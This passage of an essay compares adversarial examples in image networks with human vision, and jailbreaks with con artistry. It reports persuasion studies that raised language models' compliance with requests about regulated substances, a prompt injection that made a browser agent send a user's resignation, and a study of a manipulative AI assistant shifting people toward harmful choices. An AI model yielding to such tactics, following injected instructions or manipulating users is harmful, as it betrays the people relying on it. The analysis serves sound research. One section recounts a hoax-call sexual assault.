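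The researchers measured perturbations by their L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, and mostly studied limits up to 30. Random noise of that size hardly affects what people recognise, and perturbations designed with the standard network had little effect either. But when perturbations were designed with the best of the adversarially trained networks, about 90% of people's answers at a limit of 30 no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong label, people chose that label about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

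The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. When the researchers altered photographs they had collected from the internet and social media, people reported them as the chosen animal 55% of the time. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect. Gaziv and colleagues call the changes that worked "wormholes", because they lead to a very different category over a short distance in pixels.

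Adversarial training offers a natural explanation. The easiest way to fool a standard network is to alter patterns that it relies on but people don't notice. A network trained to ignore these patterns can be fooled only through features that are harder to change and that people also use, such as the outline of a head or the texture of fur. The match is incomplete, since people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a similarly trained network did before their answers changed as often.

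### Comparing the budgets

At first sight the wormholes refute the crocodile conjecture, but the two use different measures of size. Both put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is possible to convert one into the other. Gaziv and colleagues used images with 150,528 values. If every value changes by the full 1% that the conjecture allows, the L2 norm is

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9.

A budget of 30 is nearly eight times as large. Spread evenly, it would change every value by 7.7% of the full range, or about 20 brightness steps. The table puts the main experiments on the same scale, treating all images as if they had 150,528 values.

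| Claim or experiment | Largest change to a value | Largest L2 norm | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile conjecture | 1% | 3.9 | No change of category, according to the conjecture |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | 0.8% | 3.0 | 52% chose the predicted picture of two |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest budget | 6.3% | 24 | Few errors in naming single pictures |
| Gaziv and colleagues | No separate limit (7.7% if even) | 30 | About 90% of answers changed, 60% to a chosen label |
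| Elsayed and colleagues, main test | 12.5% | 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors at about 63 milliseconds |

The 2023 result therefore does not refute the conjecture. The attack on the panda, which changed pixel values by at most 0.007, is also at the small end of the scale, with an L2 norm of at most 2.7. None of these experiments made people mistake one animal for another with changes that small.

The table also shows that the size of the image changes alone does not explain the results. Elsayed and colleagues allowed larger changes than Gaziv and colleagues and gave people less time to look, but found a far smaller effect. The most obvious difference is that Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations from networks without adversarial training.

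An L2 budget of 30 allows quite drastic changes, because the attacker can concentrate them. In an image 224 pixels across, it is enough to change every value in a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels by half the full range. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Florian Tramèr and others on this point. Above a budget of about 20, an attacker can fool people without any model of human vision by pasting in a small picture of the target object. Under the conjecture's limit, by contrast, the attacker can't change any pixel enough to draw something new.

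There is nevertheless a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture. Ford and colleagues predict the distance to the nearest error from the rate of errors in noise, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that this argument should apply to people as well as networks. Suppose that noise with an L2 norm of 30 makes people misidentify a photograph 1% of the time. Each value in the image then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.077, and if the boundary between labels were flat, the nearest error would be only 2.33 × 0.077 ≈ 0.18 away. People would mistake a noisy photograph of bananas for a crocodile far less often, but even a rate of one in a million would put the nearest "crocodile" at 0.37, about a tenth of what the conjecture allows.

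If the conjecture is true, the boundaries in human vision must lie much farther from clear photographs than a flat boundary would. This is possible, since the adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested departed from the formula in the same direction. But that makes the conjecture a substantial claim about how human vision works, and the failure of borrowed attacks is only indirect evidence for it.

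### Neurons in a monkey's brain

Guo and colleagues got closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. They began with an adversarially trained network as a rough model of these sites and used it to design perturbations that should raise or lower each site's activity. They showed the monkey the altered pictures and used the recorded responses to improve the model before the next day's session, repeating this over six days. At the smallest limit on perturbation size, the perturbations from the last day had 2.7 times the effect of those from the second.

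Each site responds more to some kinds of picture than to others. At an average budget of about 4, the researchers could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to one from its most preferred. For example, one site that preferred pressure gauges came to respond most strongly to altered pictures of dogs. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures produced an average of 310 nerve impulses per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the preferred categories. Most of these altered pictures still did not look like the preferred category.

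A budget of 4 is almost exactly the maximum that the crocodile conjecture allows. The sites in the monkey's brain were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. This is a minimum estimate of the sites' sensitivity, because the researchers had complete access to the networks but only an imperfect model of the monkey's brain.

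Guo and colleagues asked how sight could be so reliable if its components are so easily disturbed. They suggested that either sight is less reliable than it seems or the brain corrects the errors at a later stage. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there was no paradox, because the brain probably represents what an object is through the combined activity of many neurons, so a perturbation that misleads one neuron need not mislead the animal. They added that a system can resist attack even if none of its parts can.

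The reply is convincing as far as the experiment goes. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on the screen, so nobody knows whether it would have mistaken a dog for a pressure gauge. Each perturbation also targeted a single site, and changing a judgement that depends on thousands of neurons may need a much larger change to the image. The result still removes one reason for confidence in the conjecture, the idea that changes this small never get past the early stages of vision. There is less evidence from people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used brain scans of people looking at ordinary photographs to build models of areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It tested those models with imperceptible image changes, but describes the effect of such changes on real human brain responses as unknown.

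### How far robust networks agree with people

The wormholes might suggest that adversarial training gives a network something close to human categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with newly generated pictures rather than slightly altered ones. They compared four leading adversarially trained networks, two at a time, using an image generator to search for pictures on which the two disagreed. One network might confidently label a picture "lion" while the other labelled it "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

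A participant's answer matched the majority view of the others about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to expose its weaknesses, and did no better on those on which everyone agreed.

These figures are less damaging to the networks than they look, because the average had to be 50%. The two networks being compared always gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of the two, so exactly one network matched each choice. The result shows that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than its rivals. A network that shared human categories would have scored about 86%, as the researchers confirmed by simulation, and its rivals would have scored lower.

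Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which had no part in creating the pictures, provide better evidence of a general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted standard attacks better did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable for images close to ordinary photographs, but it does little to determine how the network labels a picture far from any of them. A wormhole therefore shows that a network and a person share some of the features they use to recognise animals, but not that they would agree about animals in general.

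### Whether a changed answer is still a mistake

Researchers usually keep the change to a picture too small to affect what people see, which ensures that the correct answer stays the same. When 90% of people stop calling an altered picture a frog, the correct answer may have changed, so it is no longer obvious that they are wrong.

Elsayed and colleagues noted that if the correct label is whatever people say, nobody could create an adversarial example for people, because a change that altered their answer would also alter the correct label. They therefore took the original photograph's label as correct, and relied on people with unlimited time to confirm that the perturbation had not changed it. By that standard, participants who briefly took a spider for a snake made a mistake. The researchers added that anyone who wanted to fool people with no time limit would need another way to establish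 the correct label.

The wormholes and some smaller changes need such a standard. For the wormholes, people's answers hardly changed when they had 800 milliseconds instead of 100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes two attacks on an unusually robust system. The attacks changed pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255, a common limit in research on defences. The system labelled a house "road" and a view of the sea "mountain". When Fort showed the altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, most people gave the same answers as the system. Two pictures and an informal poll are weak evidence, and a short list of labels can inflate agreement, as Dujmović and colleagues found. But standard benchmarks would count both answers as failures of the system, and Fort argues that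 this scoring needs to change.

Suppose someone repaints a speed-limit sign from 30 to 80. A driver who reads it as 80 has read the sign correctly but is wrong about the speed limit. Similarly, a person who says "dog" after a wormhole attack may be right about what the picture now looks like and wrong about what was in front of the camera. Whether the answer is an error depends on which of the two the person was asked about.

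The choice of standard also matters when the changes to an image are large. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, obvious changes to small photographs while keeping a network's original label. At an L2 norm of 16, which for images of this size is an average change of nearly 30% per value, the objects had become coloured noise. The network still gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence, while a second network not used in the attack got only 48.5% right. Five people in a pilot study also did much worse than the first network. The network is right and the people are wrong if the correct answer is what the camera photographed, but if it is what anyone could reasonably see in the altered picture, the network is confidently naming an object that is no longer visible.

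The first reading does not show that the network understands frogs better than people do, since the attacker built the picture to preserve the network's answer. The same caution applies to wormholes. When an adversarially trained network and most people both start calling a picture a dog, the network's answer is not evidence that it understands dogs less well than they do. The altered panda is different because "gibbon" is wrong by both standards. The original photograph shows a panda, and people still see one in the altered picture.

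## How far attackers' access explains the difference

Researchers who attack a network can usually read its parameters, but nobody can read a brain's. This must explain some of the difference between the results for networks and for people, and the more it explains, the weaker the panda example is as evidence of a difference in understanding.

### What attackers can do only to a model

Someone with a complete copy of a model has at least five advantages over someone who is trying to fool a person.

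| What an attacker can do to a model | How this raises measured vulnerability | Nearest equivalent with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read its parameters and compute gradients | One calculation shows which way to push every pixel | Fit a network to people's answers or brain activity, and attack the network |
| Copy it | The attacker can run thousands of trials at once, in private | Practise on other people and hope the target responds as they did |
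| Reset it to the same state | Any change in the answer comes from the change in the input | Wait for the effects of the last attempt to wear off |
| Try again without leaving a memory | A failed attempt gives no warning | Approach a stranger |
| Reuse a success | An attack that works once can work on every copy | Repeat the trick on people who have not heard of it |

Gradients are especially useful for attacks on images. Without them, an attacker could change the 150,528 values in a photograph one at a time and see how each change affects the target's answer. A person giving one answer a second would need about 42 hours for one photograph, and changing a single value would almost never affect her answer. Good black-box attacks need far fewer answers, but they work best on a target that gives the same answer to the same picture every time, which people don't.

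Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all five advantages. Attackers of a commercial chatbot have fewer, because the company can keep the parameters secret, close accounts, and record suspicious requests even if the model doesn't remember them.

### A thousand tries

Suppose an attack works 0.5% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

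1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ,

which is 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. A model that resists 199 attempts out of 200 will almost certainly fail against someone who can keep trying.

Attempts to fool the same person are not independent, because people learn from how others treat them. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people repeatedly decide how much money to entrust to a partner, reports that in most studies people adjusted to how trustworthy the partner was, although their earlier biases still had some influence. Suppose each failed attempt makes a person suspicious enough to halve the chance that the next one works. The chances are then 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, and the total stays just below 1% however long the attacker continues. After 1,000 attempts, the model looks about a hundred times as easy to fool as the person,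 although both were equally likely to fall for the first.

Attempts on a model may not be independent either. If the 0.5% is an average over 200 requests, one that always works and 199 that never do, repeating a request doesn't help. But in practice repetition often helps, as it did when researchers put harmful requests to Llama 2 fifty times each.

Mass fraud gets around people's suspicion by trying each person only once. A fraudster who sends the same false message to 1,000 strangers, each with a 0.5% chance of believing it, can expect about five victims and has a 99% chance of at least one. The odds are the same for 1,000 attempts on the model, but a single success there fools the system that every customer uses, whereas the fraudster has fooled only a few of the strangers. The two cases are more alike when fooling any one person is enough, for instance when each of 1,000 employees has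 a password to the same network.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an attacker some of the missing access. They used records of people playing an ordinary version of a simple game to train a small neural network to predict what people would do next. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards choices they had picked. Finally, the adversary played against new participants.

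Dezfouli and colleagues had to train the adversary against the network because, they note, training it directly on people would take too long. They tested versions of the adversary after as many as 900,000 training steps. In two of the three games, the network also tracked each new participant's choices, so the adversary could adapt to the person it was playing.

Their first game came from research on "choice engineering". *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to test whether quantitative models steer people's choices better than psychological rules of thumb. Players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. The adversary, which tried to steer players toward a target square, had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. It tended to place rewards on the target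 square when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

The result shows that people are easy to steer, but it hardly shows that they misunderstood the game. A player who kept finding rewards on the left and none on the right had good reason to prefer the left. The adversary controlled the evidence the player saw, whereas the attacker who altered the panda picture left enough evidence in it to identify the panda.

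The second game is a better test of mistakes. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could only change the order of the 350 shapes, and this time it did not see the player's responses. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had been more likely to make mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. These errors were lapses of attention by people who knew what to do, so they fit the distinction between competence and performance.

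In the third game, a participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a partner that chose its repayments at random did. Another adversary, trained to make both players' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them. Researchers can therefore use the same method to find ways of exploiting people or of encouraging them to cooperate.

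In the first game, the adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and it kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance when it played real people. The participants were not the people whose choices had trained the network, which suggests that people are similar enough for a model of one group to help against another. An adversary did much worse when Dezfouli and colleagues trained it against a standard learning algorithm and then used it on their network of human choices, which chose the target only 58.1% of the time.

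Participants had little reason to be on their guard, because they received only 40 cents, plus a cent for each smiling face in the first game or each unit of money in the third.

### Pictures designed from brain recordings

Neuroscientists have also built images from the responses of single neurons. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues first showed a monkey 40 random textures for a tenth of a second each. They kept the ten that most excited a chosen neuron or small group of neurons, and an image generator produced 30 new ones by mixing and altering the codes for the more successful images. They repeated this up to 250 times over one to three hours, for as long as the monkey kept looking at the screen.

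This method needs no knowledge of the brain's connections. The response to the evolving pictures changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, and almost always grew. The best evolved picture produced a significantly stronger response than the best comparison picture in 24 experiments, and a significantly weaker response in one. The attacker still couldn't reset the target to its earlier state. One neuron's response to unchanged comparison pictures fell during the session, presumably because the cell had adapted to them.

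Pouya Bashivan and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the activity of neurons they had recorded in monkeys' V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. They then effectively ran the model in reverse, starting from the activity they wanted and working back to an image that should produce it (Simons Foundation, 2019).

A model of this kind is least reliable on the unusual pictures that an attacker would want to make. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, found that a model based on ResNet-50 predicted responses well at 85% of the recording sites for pictures of natural objects, but at only 38% for synthetic patterns. Dezfouli and colleagues had warned of the same problem, since an adversary may push people into situations that never came up in the data about them. A borrowed attack may therefore fail on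 people because the attacker's model was wrong about those pictures, not because human vision is robust.

More recent work has narrowed the gap further. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex of each monkey. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings overnight, used it to alter photographs, and showed these to the monkey the next day. The changes were nearly invisible. One site that produced between 54 and 294 nerve impulses per second for ordinary photographs produced 514 on average for the altered ones, while activity at the other sites changed little. Across their experiments with more varied targets, the intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects.

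The network had predicted a better ratio of intended to unintended effects than this. To see how much of the shortfall came from having to infer the brain's responses, the researchers ran a simulation in which units from the same network replaced the monkey's brain. The attacker's model then had exactly the right internal features and only had to learn from responses how they combined. Even with as many pictures as ImageNet contains, the ratio was five times worse than predicted. This is useful evidence of what attackers lose without direct access, but it measures how precisely they can control activity, not how often they can cause a mistake.

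None of these experiments with images tested whether the monkey misidentified anything, and disturbing a few neurons does not necessarily mislead it. Lonnqvist and colleagues also warn that a small sample of neurons may miss much of the information the brain uses. The recordings covered about ten sites in a region of roughly ten million neurons.

Evidence for the further step, from brain activity to behaviour, is thin. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a network to choose where and when to stimulate two monkeys' brains electrically. In one experiment, the monkeys' behaviour correlated with the network's predictions, but stimulation had no statistically significant overall effect on behaviour. In the other, stimulation shifted behaviour, but the shifts did not clearly correlate with the predictions. Deteriorated recording signals prevented further tests.

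In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) treated the human brain as a black box. Ten participants memorised a picture and then viewed generated ones while sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The system used the recordings to choose the next pictures, which participants rated as increasingly similar to the one they had memorised. In a separate test, the system used people's ratings of how happy each picture made them feel, and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that a system can adapt to one person within ten rounds. But it didn't fool anyone, because people who report feeling happier after seeing more pleasant pictures haven't made a mistake.

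### Failures that need no special access

A sceptic can reply that networks also fail when the attacker has no inside access. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks to design images, then tested the images on people and on two other networks, which is close to an equal comparison. The images fooled those two networks far more often than they fooled people.

The comparison was unequal because both attacked networks used designs that also appeared among the ten, so the attackers had practised on networks much like their targets but only on distant approximations of human vision. Gaziv and colleagues made black-box attacks on people using adversarially trained networks, which model human vision better. These attacks needed only about twice the perturbation that attacks on a similarly trained network did. Much of the gap in the earlier study may therefore reflect the attackers' poor model of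 people. People still withstood larger perturbations, though, and the networks they were compared with were unusually robust, unlike the kind that misclassified the panda.

Other failures are harder to attribute to access. Image networks do much worse than people when someone adds random noise to the images, which requires no knowledge of the network. Ordinary users noticed language models miscounting the r's in "strawberry" without running any search. A program that could query KataGo's network discovered a strategy for beating it, but a Go expert then won with that strategy without using a computer during the games.

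Attackers can also manipulate people without knowing anything about their brains. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed emotional dilemmas with an AI assistant. Their preferences shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant was manipulative, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. Giving the manipulative assistant additional strategies had about the same effect (41.5%). Ordinary conversation can evidently mislead people as well as models, so people do not necessarily compare well with models just because attackers lack access to their brains.

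The sceptic can also argue, without relying on any comparison, that access helps an attacker find an error but doesn't create it. The network would have classified the altered panda image as a gibbon even if nobody had computed the alteration.

This is correct, but it shows only that the network has the flaw. To conclude that the network doesn't understand what a panda is, one must also assume that a system that did understand wouldn't have the flaw. People are the main evidence for that assumption, but nobody has searched human vision for errors as thoroughly as researchers have searched networks. Attackers' greater access to networks therefore weakens the case that understanding would have prevented the mistake.

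### What an equal test would look like

A fair test would give the attacker only the target's answers, whether the target was a person or a network. The attacker could fit a model to each target's answers and use it to design the attacks. The two models should predict their targets about equally well on altered pictures, because otherwise the attacker would again know one target better than the other. Both targets would face the same limit on perturbation size, the same number of attempts and a control such as the upside-down perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues used.

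The test needs two versions to account for memory. In the first, each attempt would involve a new person or a model with no record of earlier attempts. In the second, the same person would face repeated attempts, and the model would receive a record of the earlier ones. The second version suits language models better than image classifiers, most of which cannot use such a record.

Stakes are the hardest condition to match between people and networks. Researchers can pay people for correct answers and warn them that someone is trying to mislead them, but payment has no effect on a classifier. Adversarial training, which penalises a network for errors under attack, may be the nearest equivalent. If so, it would be fairer to compare warned, well-paid people with adversarially trained networks, and unsuspecting people with standard networks.

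Suppose the attack in the version without memory raised the network's error rate by 60 percentage points and people's by 50. Attackers' access would then explain most of the usual difference, and being easy to fool would be poor evidence against understanding. If people's error rate instead rose by only 5 points, the sceptic would have much better evidence that people grasp something the network has missed, especially if the result held for many kinds of pictures and attacks.

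People and the model might also do equally well against a single attempt, but only the people might become suspicious afterwards. An attacker would then find the model far easier to fool over repeated attempts. That difference would come from how each responds to being attacked, and a system can be poor at noticing deception while still knowing quite well what a panda is.

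## Whether con artistry is the human counterpart of jailbreaks

People can also be poor at noticing deception, and fraudsters exploit this. Suppose a bookkeeper gets an email that seems to come from a regular supplier and says that its bank details have changed. She pays the next invoice into the new account, which belongs to a thief. Nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand bookkeeping. She knew what an invoice was and that she shouldn't send the company's money to strangers, and paying would have been right if the email had been true.

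Jailbreakers often do much the same to a language model by supplying a context in which the forbidden answer looks appropriate. Anyone who treats a jailbreak as evidence that a model lacks understanding in general has to explain why the bookkeeper's mistake is not evidence that she lacks it too.

The answer may depend partly on whether the attacker lies. Suppose a man falsely tells the library assistant that he wrote the novel he is asking about. If the assistant believes him and names the murderer, it makes the same mistake as the bookkeeper, because the rule exists to protect people who don't know the ending. In the game of make-believe, the reader really was playing a game and told no lies, but the rule still applied. A librarian who gave away the ending because of the game couldn't say that anyone had misinformed her. Con artistry is therefore a close match for jailbreaks that depend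 on false claims the target can't check, and a looser match for those that only make a request look different.

### How often false stories work on people

UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, regularly sends its staff simulated phishing emails, which pose as genuine messages to get people to click a link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of these emails from 2023, covering 19,789 employees. Each employee received one email a month from a set of ten.

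In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on the link. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, and one person had clicked every time. The average click rate across all the emails was about 13%. In jailbreak terms, that is the attack success rate per attempt, and 56% is the rate per target.

The rate depended heavily on the story. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their email password, compared with 30.8% for one about the hospital's vacation policy. The hospital had randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups saw a lesson about phishing whenever they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. However, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of training that people ignore than about whether they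 can learn.

Clicking is also a mild mistake, because it does not reveal a password and a genuine notice about vacations might look much the same. The hospital had set its email software to let the test messages through, so employees saw some that a filter might normally have stopped.

Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from just over $12 billion the year before, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress by the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI counted $17.7 billion in losses from online fraud in the same year. The two totals overlap, because the FTC's database includes reports made to the FBI. Most victims never complain to either agency, and the FTC estimated that the true losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.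 Fraud therefore works on many people, but these figures don't measure how often an attempt succeeds, because nobody counts the attempts that fail.

### A police officer on the telephone

In 2025, people reported losing about $920 million to scammers who posed as government officials, according to the FTC. Between 1994 and 2004, a man who telephoned American fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer even persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. In *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009), Judge Acree wrote for the Kentucky Court of Appeals that the hoax had worked more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone.

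In April 2004, the man called a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. He told an assistant manager that he was investigating the theft of a purse or wallet, and described a suspect who she thought matched an 18-year-old employee. He said the managers could search the young woman in the office, or the police could arrest her and search her at the station. The employee agreed to be searched in the office. The caller's demands grew over the next three hours, while she repeatedly objected and asked to leave. At his request, the assistant manager brought in her own fiancé, who did not work there. The fiancé followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. He later went to prison.

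Others who spoke to the caller reacted differently. A cook told the assistant manager that the situation was unacceptable and walked out of the office, but did nothing more to stop it. Later, a maintenance worker took the phone, and he and several colleagues realised the call was a fraud. Prosecutors charged a Florida security guard with making it, but he was acquitted, and the court treated the caller as unknown.

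The expert witnesses agreed that the hoax worked because people have a strong instinct to obey apparent authority. The false identity alone does not explain its success. A notice to managers in ABC News' *McDonald's Response* says that no legitimate police force would ever ask for such a search, so the request would have been wrong even from a real officer. The assistant manager's mistake was therefore worse than the bookkeeper's and more like the library assistant's, because she let the man's apparent authority outweigh what he asked for.

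Even so, it would be strange to say she did not understand what a search was, or what the police do. The court found that McDonald's knew about the calls and chose not to warn its restaurants, and that proper training or a warning would have kept the calls from succeeding again. McDonald's says it did warn managers. If the court was right, the staff already had nearly everything they needed to see through the call. KataGo, by contrast, kept losing to new kinds of ring after training on thousands of old ones. The phishing trial is less encouraging about people, but it tested whether lessons about one email helped with later, different ones, whereas the hoax caller used much the same story for ten years.

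### Classic persuasion, tried on language models

If jailbreaks resemble con artistry, the tactics that work on people should also work on models. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who described seven principles of persuasion in *Influence*, later joined a team that tested them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025, *Call Me A Jerk*). According to PsyPost, the team held 28,000 conversations, asking the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. The model complied 33.3% of the time when they simply asked and 72.0% of the time when they used one of the seven principles.

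In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their test on three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help making six regulated substances. For each persuasion principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and another of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in all. The models complied 35.3% of the time without a persuasion principle and 51.3% of the time with one.

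| Principle | How it works on people | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | They try to act consistently with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | They cooperate with people they like | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | They feel obliged to return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | They value what may soon be unavailable | 54% | 63% |
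| Social proof | They copy what others like them do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | They favour members of their own group | 23% | 45% |

The effect was positive for every principle in every model, and statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations. The absolute rates are less meaningful, because Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to discuss, where persuasion could make the most difference. They also warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects varied with the wording. The increase was 16 percentage points, compared with 39 in the first study. Knowledge at Wharton reports that newer models seem harder to sway, but the requests had changed too, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

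Meincke and colleagues call this susceptibility "parahuman". They suggest that models learn it from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and go along with their friends, and that developers reinforce it by rewarding answers that seem polite and cooperative. Some models detected the tactics, and their written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

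The study is good evidence that the same tactics push people and models in the same direction. It does not show whether models are easier to push, because Meincke and colleagues describe no group of people who faced the same requests. Some of the tactics also carry information. A request from an expert is somewhat more likely to be legitimate than one from a stranger, so giving it more weight isn't foolish in itself, although the model could not check the claim of expertise.

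Meincke and colleagues also write that models behave this way "despite lacking subjective experience or understanding", but they did not test for either. If people respond to the same tactics and do understand what they are doing, a model's response to those tactics can't show that it lacks understanding.

### Whether prompt injection is a kind of scam

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like "scams and social engineering on the web", will probably never be fully solved. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away access or information. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read a user's email and act on it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

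OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a reason for the comparison. Early attacks could be bare instructions on a web page, which models often followed. As models got better at ignoring these, attackers began to surround their instructions with plausible details about office work. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests. Filters rarely catch these messages, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filters often lack the necessary context.

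OpenAI therefore recommends treating an AI agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so it limits how much each worker can refund. This advice is sensible whether or not neural networks understand, since it assumes only that deception sometimes succeeds.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, because models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can train people to spot scams, but only the developer can fix the model. On this view, the comparison makes a product defect seem like a normal part of life.

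The lessons at UC San Diego Health helped little, which weakens the point about training. The persuasion experiments also suggest that models have some of the weaknesses that The Decoder attributes to people. The technical flaw is real, though, and it makes some prompt injections unlike ordinary scams. The thief who wrote to the bookkeeper had to convince her that the message came from the supplier, but an attacker may not need a story if the model mistakes the attacker's text for the user's own words.

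### What the restaurant worker can rely on

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan emphasise how people differ from language models. In their example, a drive-through worker would refuse a customer's order to hand over the contents of the cash drawer, while a language model would obey a comparable order. On Schneier on Security, they credit people with several layers of defence: instincts about what is normal and risky, memory of who has proved trustworthy, and workplace rules about what needs approval. Even a customer who brought a camera crew and claimed to be filming a commercial would have only a slim chance of getting the money.

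Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, groupthink and false urgency that would not fool a third-grader. They offer no measurements, and the evidence is mixed. In the 2026 persuasion study, liking and scarcity raised compliance by only 7 and 9 points, although social proof raised it by 19. Adults fall for false urgency too. The FTC describes expensive scams in which a bogus warning, often in a bank's name, persuades people to move their savings to "protect" the money. Schneier and Raghavan themselves mention the hoax police calls, which succeeded in the same kind of restaurant as in their example.

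Their example is still a fair challenge, because the caller had to work much harder than their imaginary customer. He invented an investigation, described a suspect who seemed to match a real employee, and kept talking for hours. If he had simply ordered someone to carry out a strip search, without a story to justify it, he would almost certainly have failed. Models have obeyed orders that came with no justification, and why people resist such orders needs an explanation.

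Some of that resistance comes from the worker's circumstances. She could lose her job if she gave the money away, and she would remember a customer who had tried the same trick the day before. A model has no job to lose and usually begins each conversation with no memory of the last. She can also see that the person giving the order is a customer in a car, and she knows her manager's voice, whereas a model receives everything as text. Schneier and Raghavan note that a chatbot will say, if asked, that a restaurant worker should not hand over the money. But it can't easily tell whether it is actually running a restaurant's ordering system or answering a hypothetical question.

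People do worse without these cues. The targets of the hoax call and the phishing emails had little to go on besides the words. A closer human equivalent of the model might be a temporary worker on her first day, alone in a room, who receives every message, including those from her manager, as a typed note under the door. She would probably obey some notes that the worker at the window would dismiss.

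Being able to ask a colleague also matters. Schneier and Raghavan point out that an unsure worker can ask her boss, whereas a model tends to decide on its own. At Mount Washington, the fraud was exposed when people who had not been listening for hours discussed the call. Involving someone else does not always help, since the assistant manager had already brought in her fiancé, who obeyed the caller. But developers can give a model a similar option. Before ChatGPT sends information from a conversation to an outside party, OpenAI's software can show the user what it would send and ask for confirmation.

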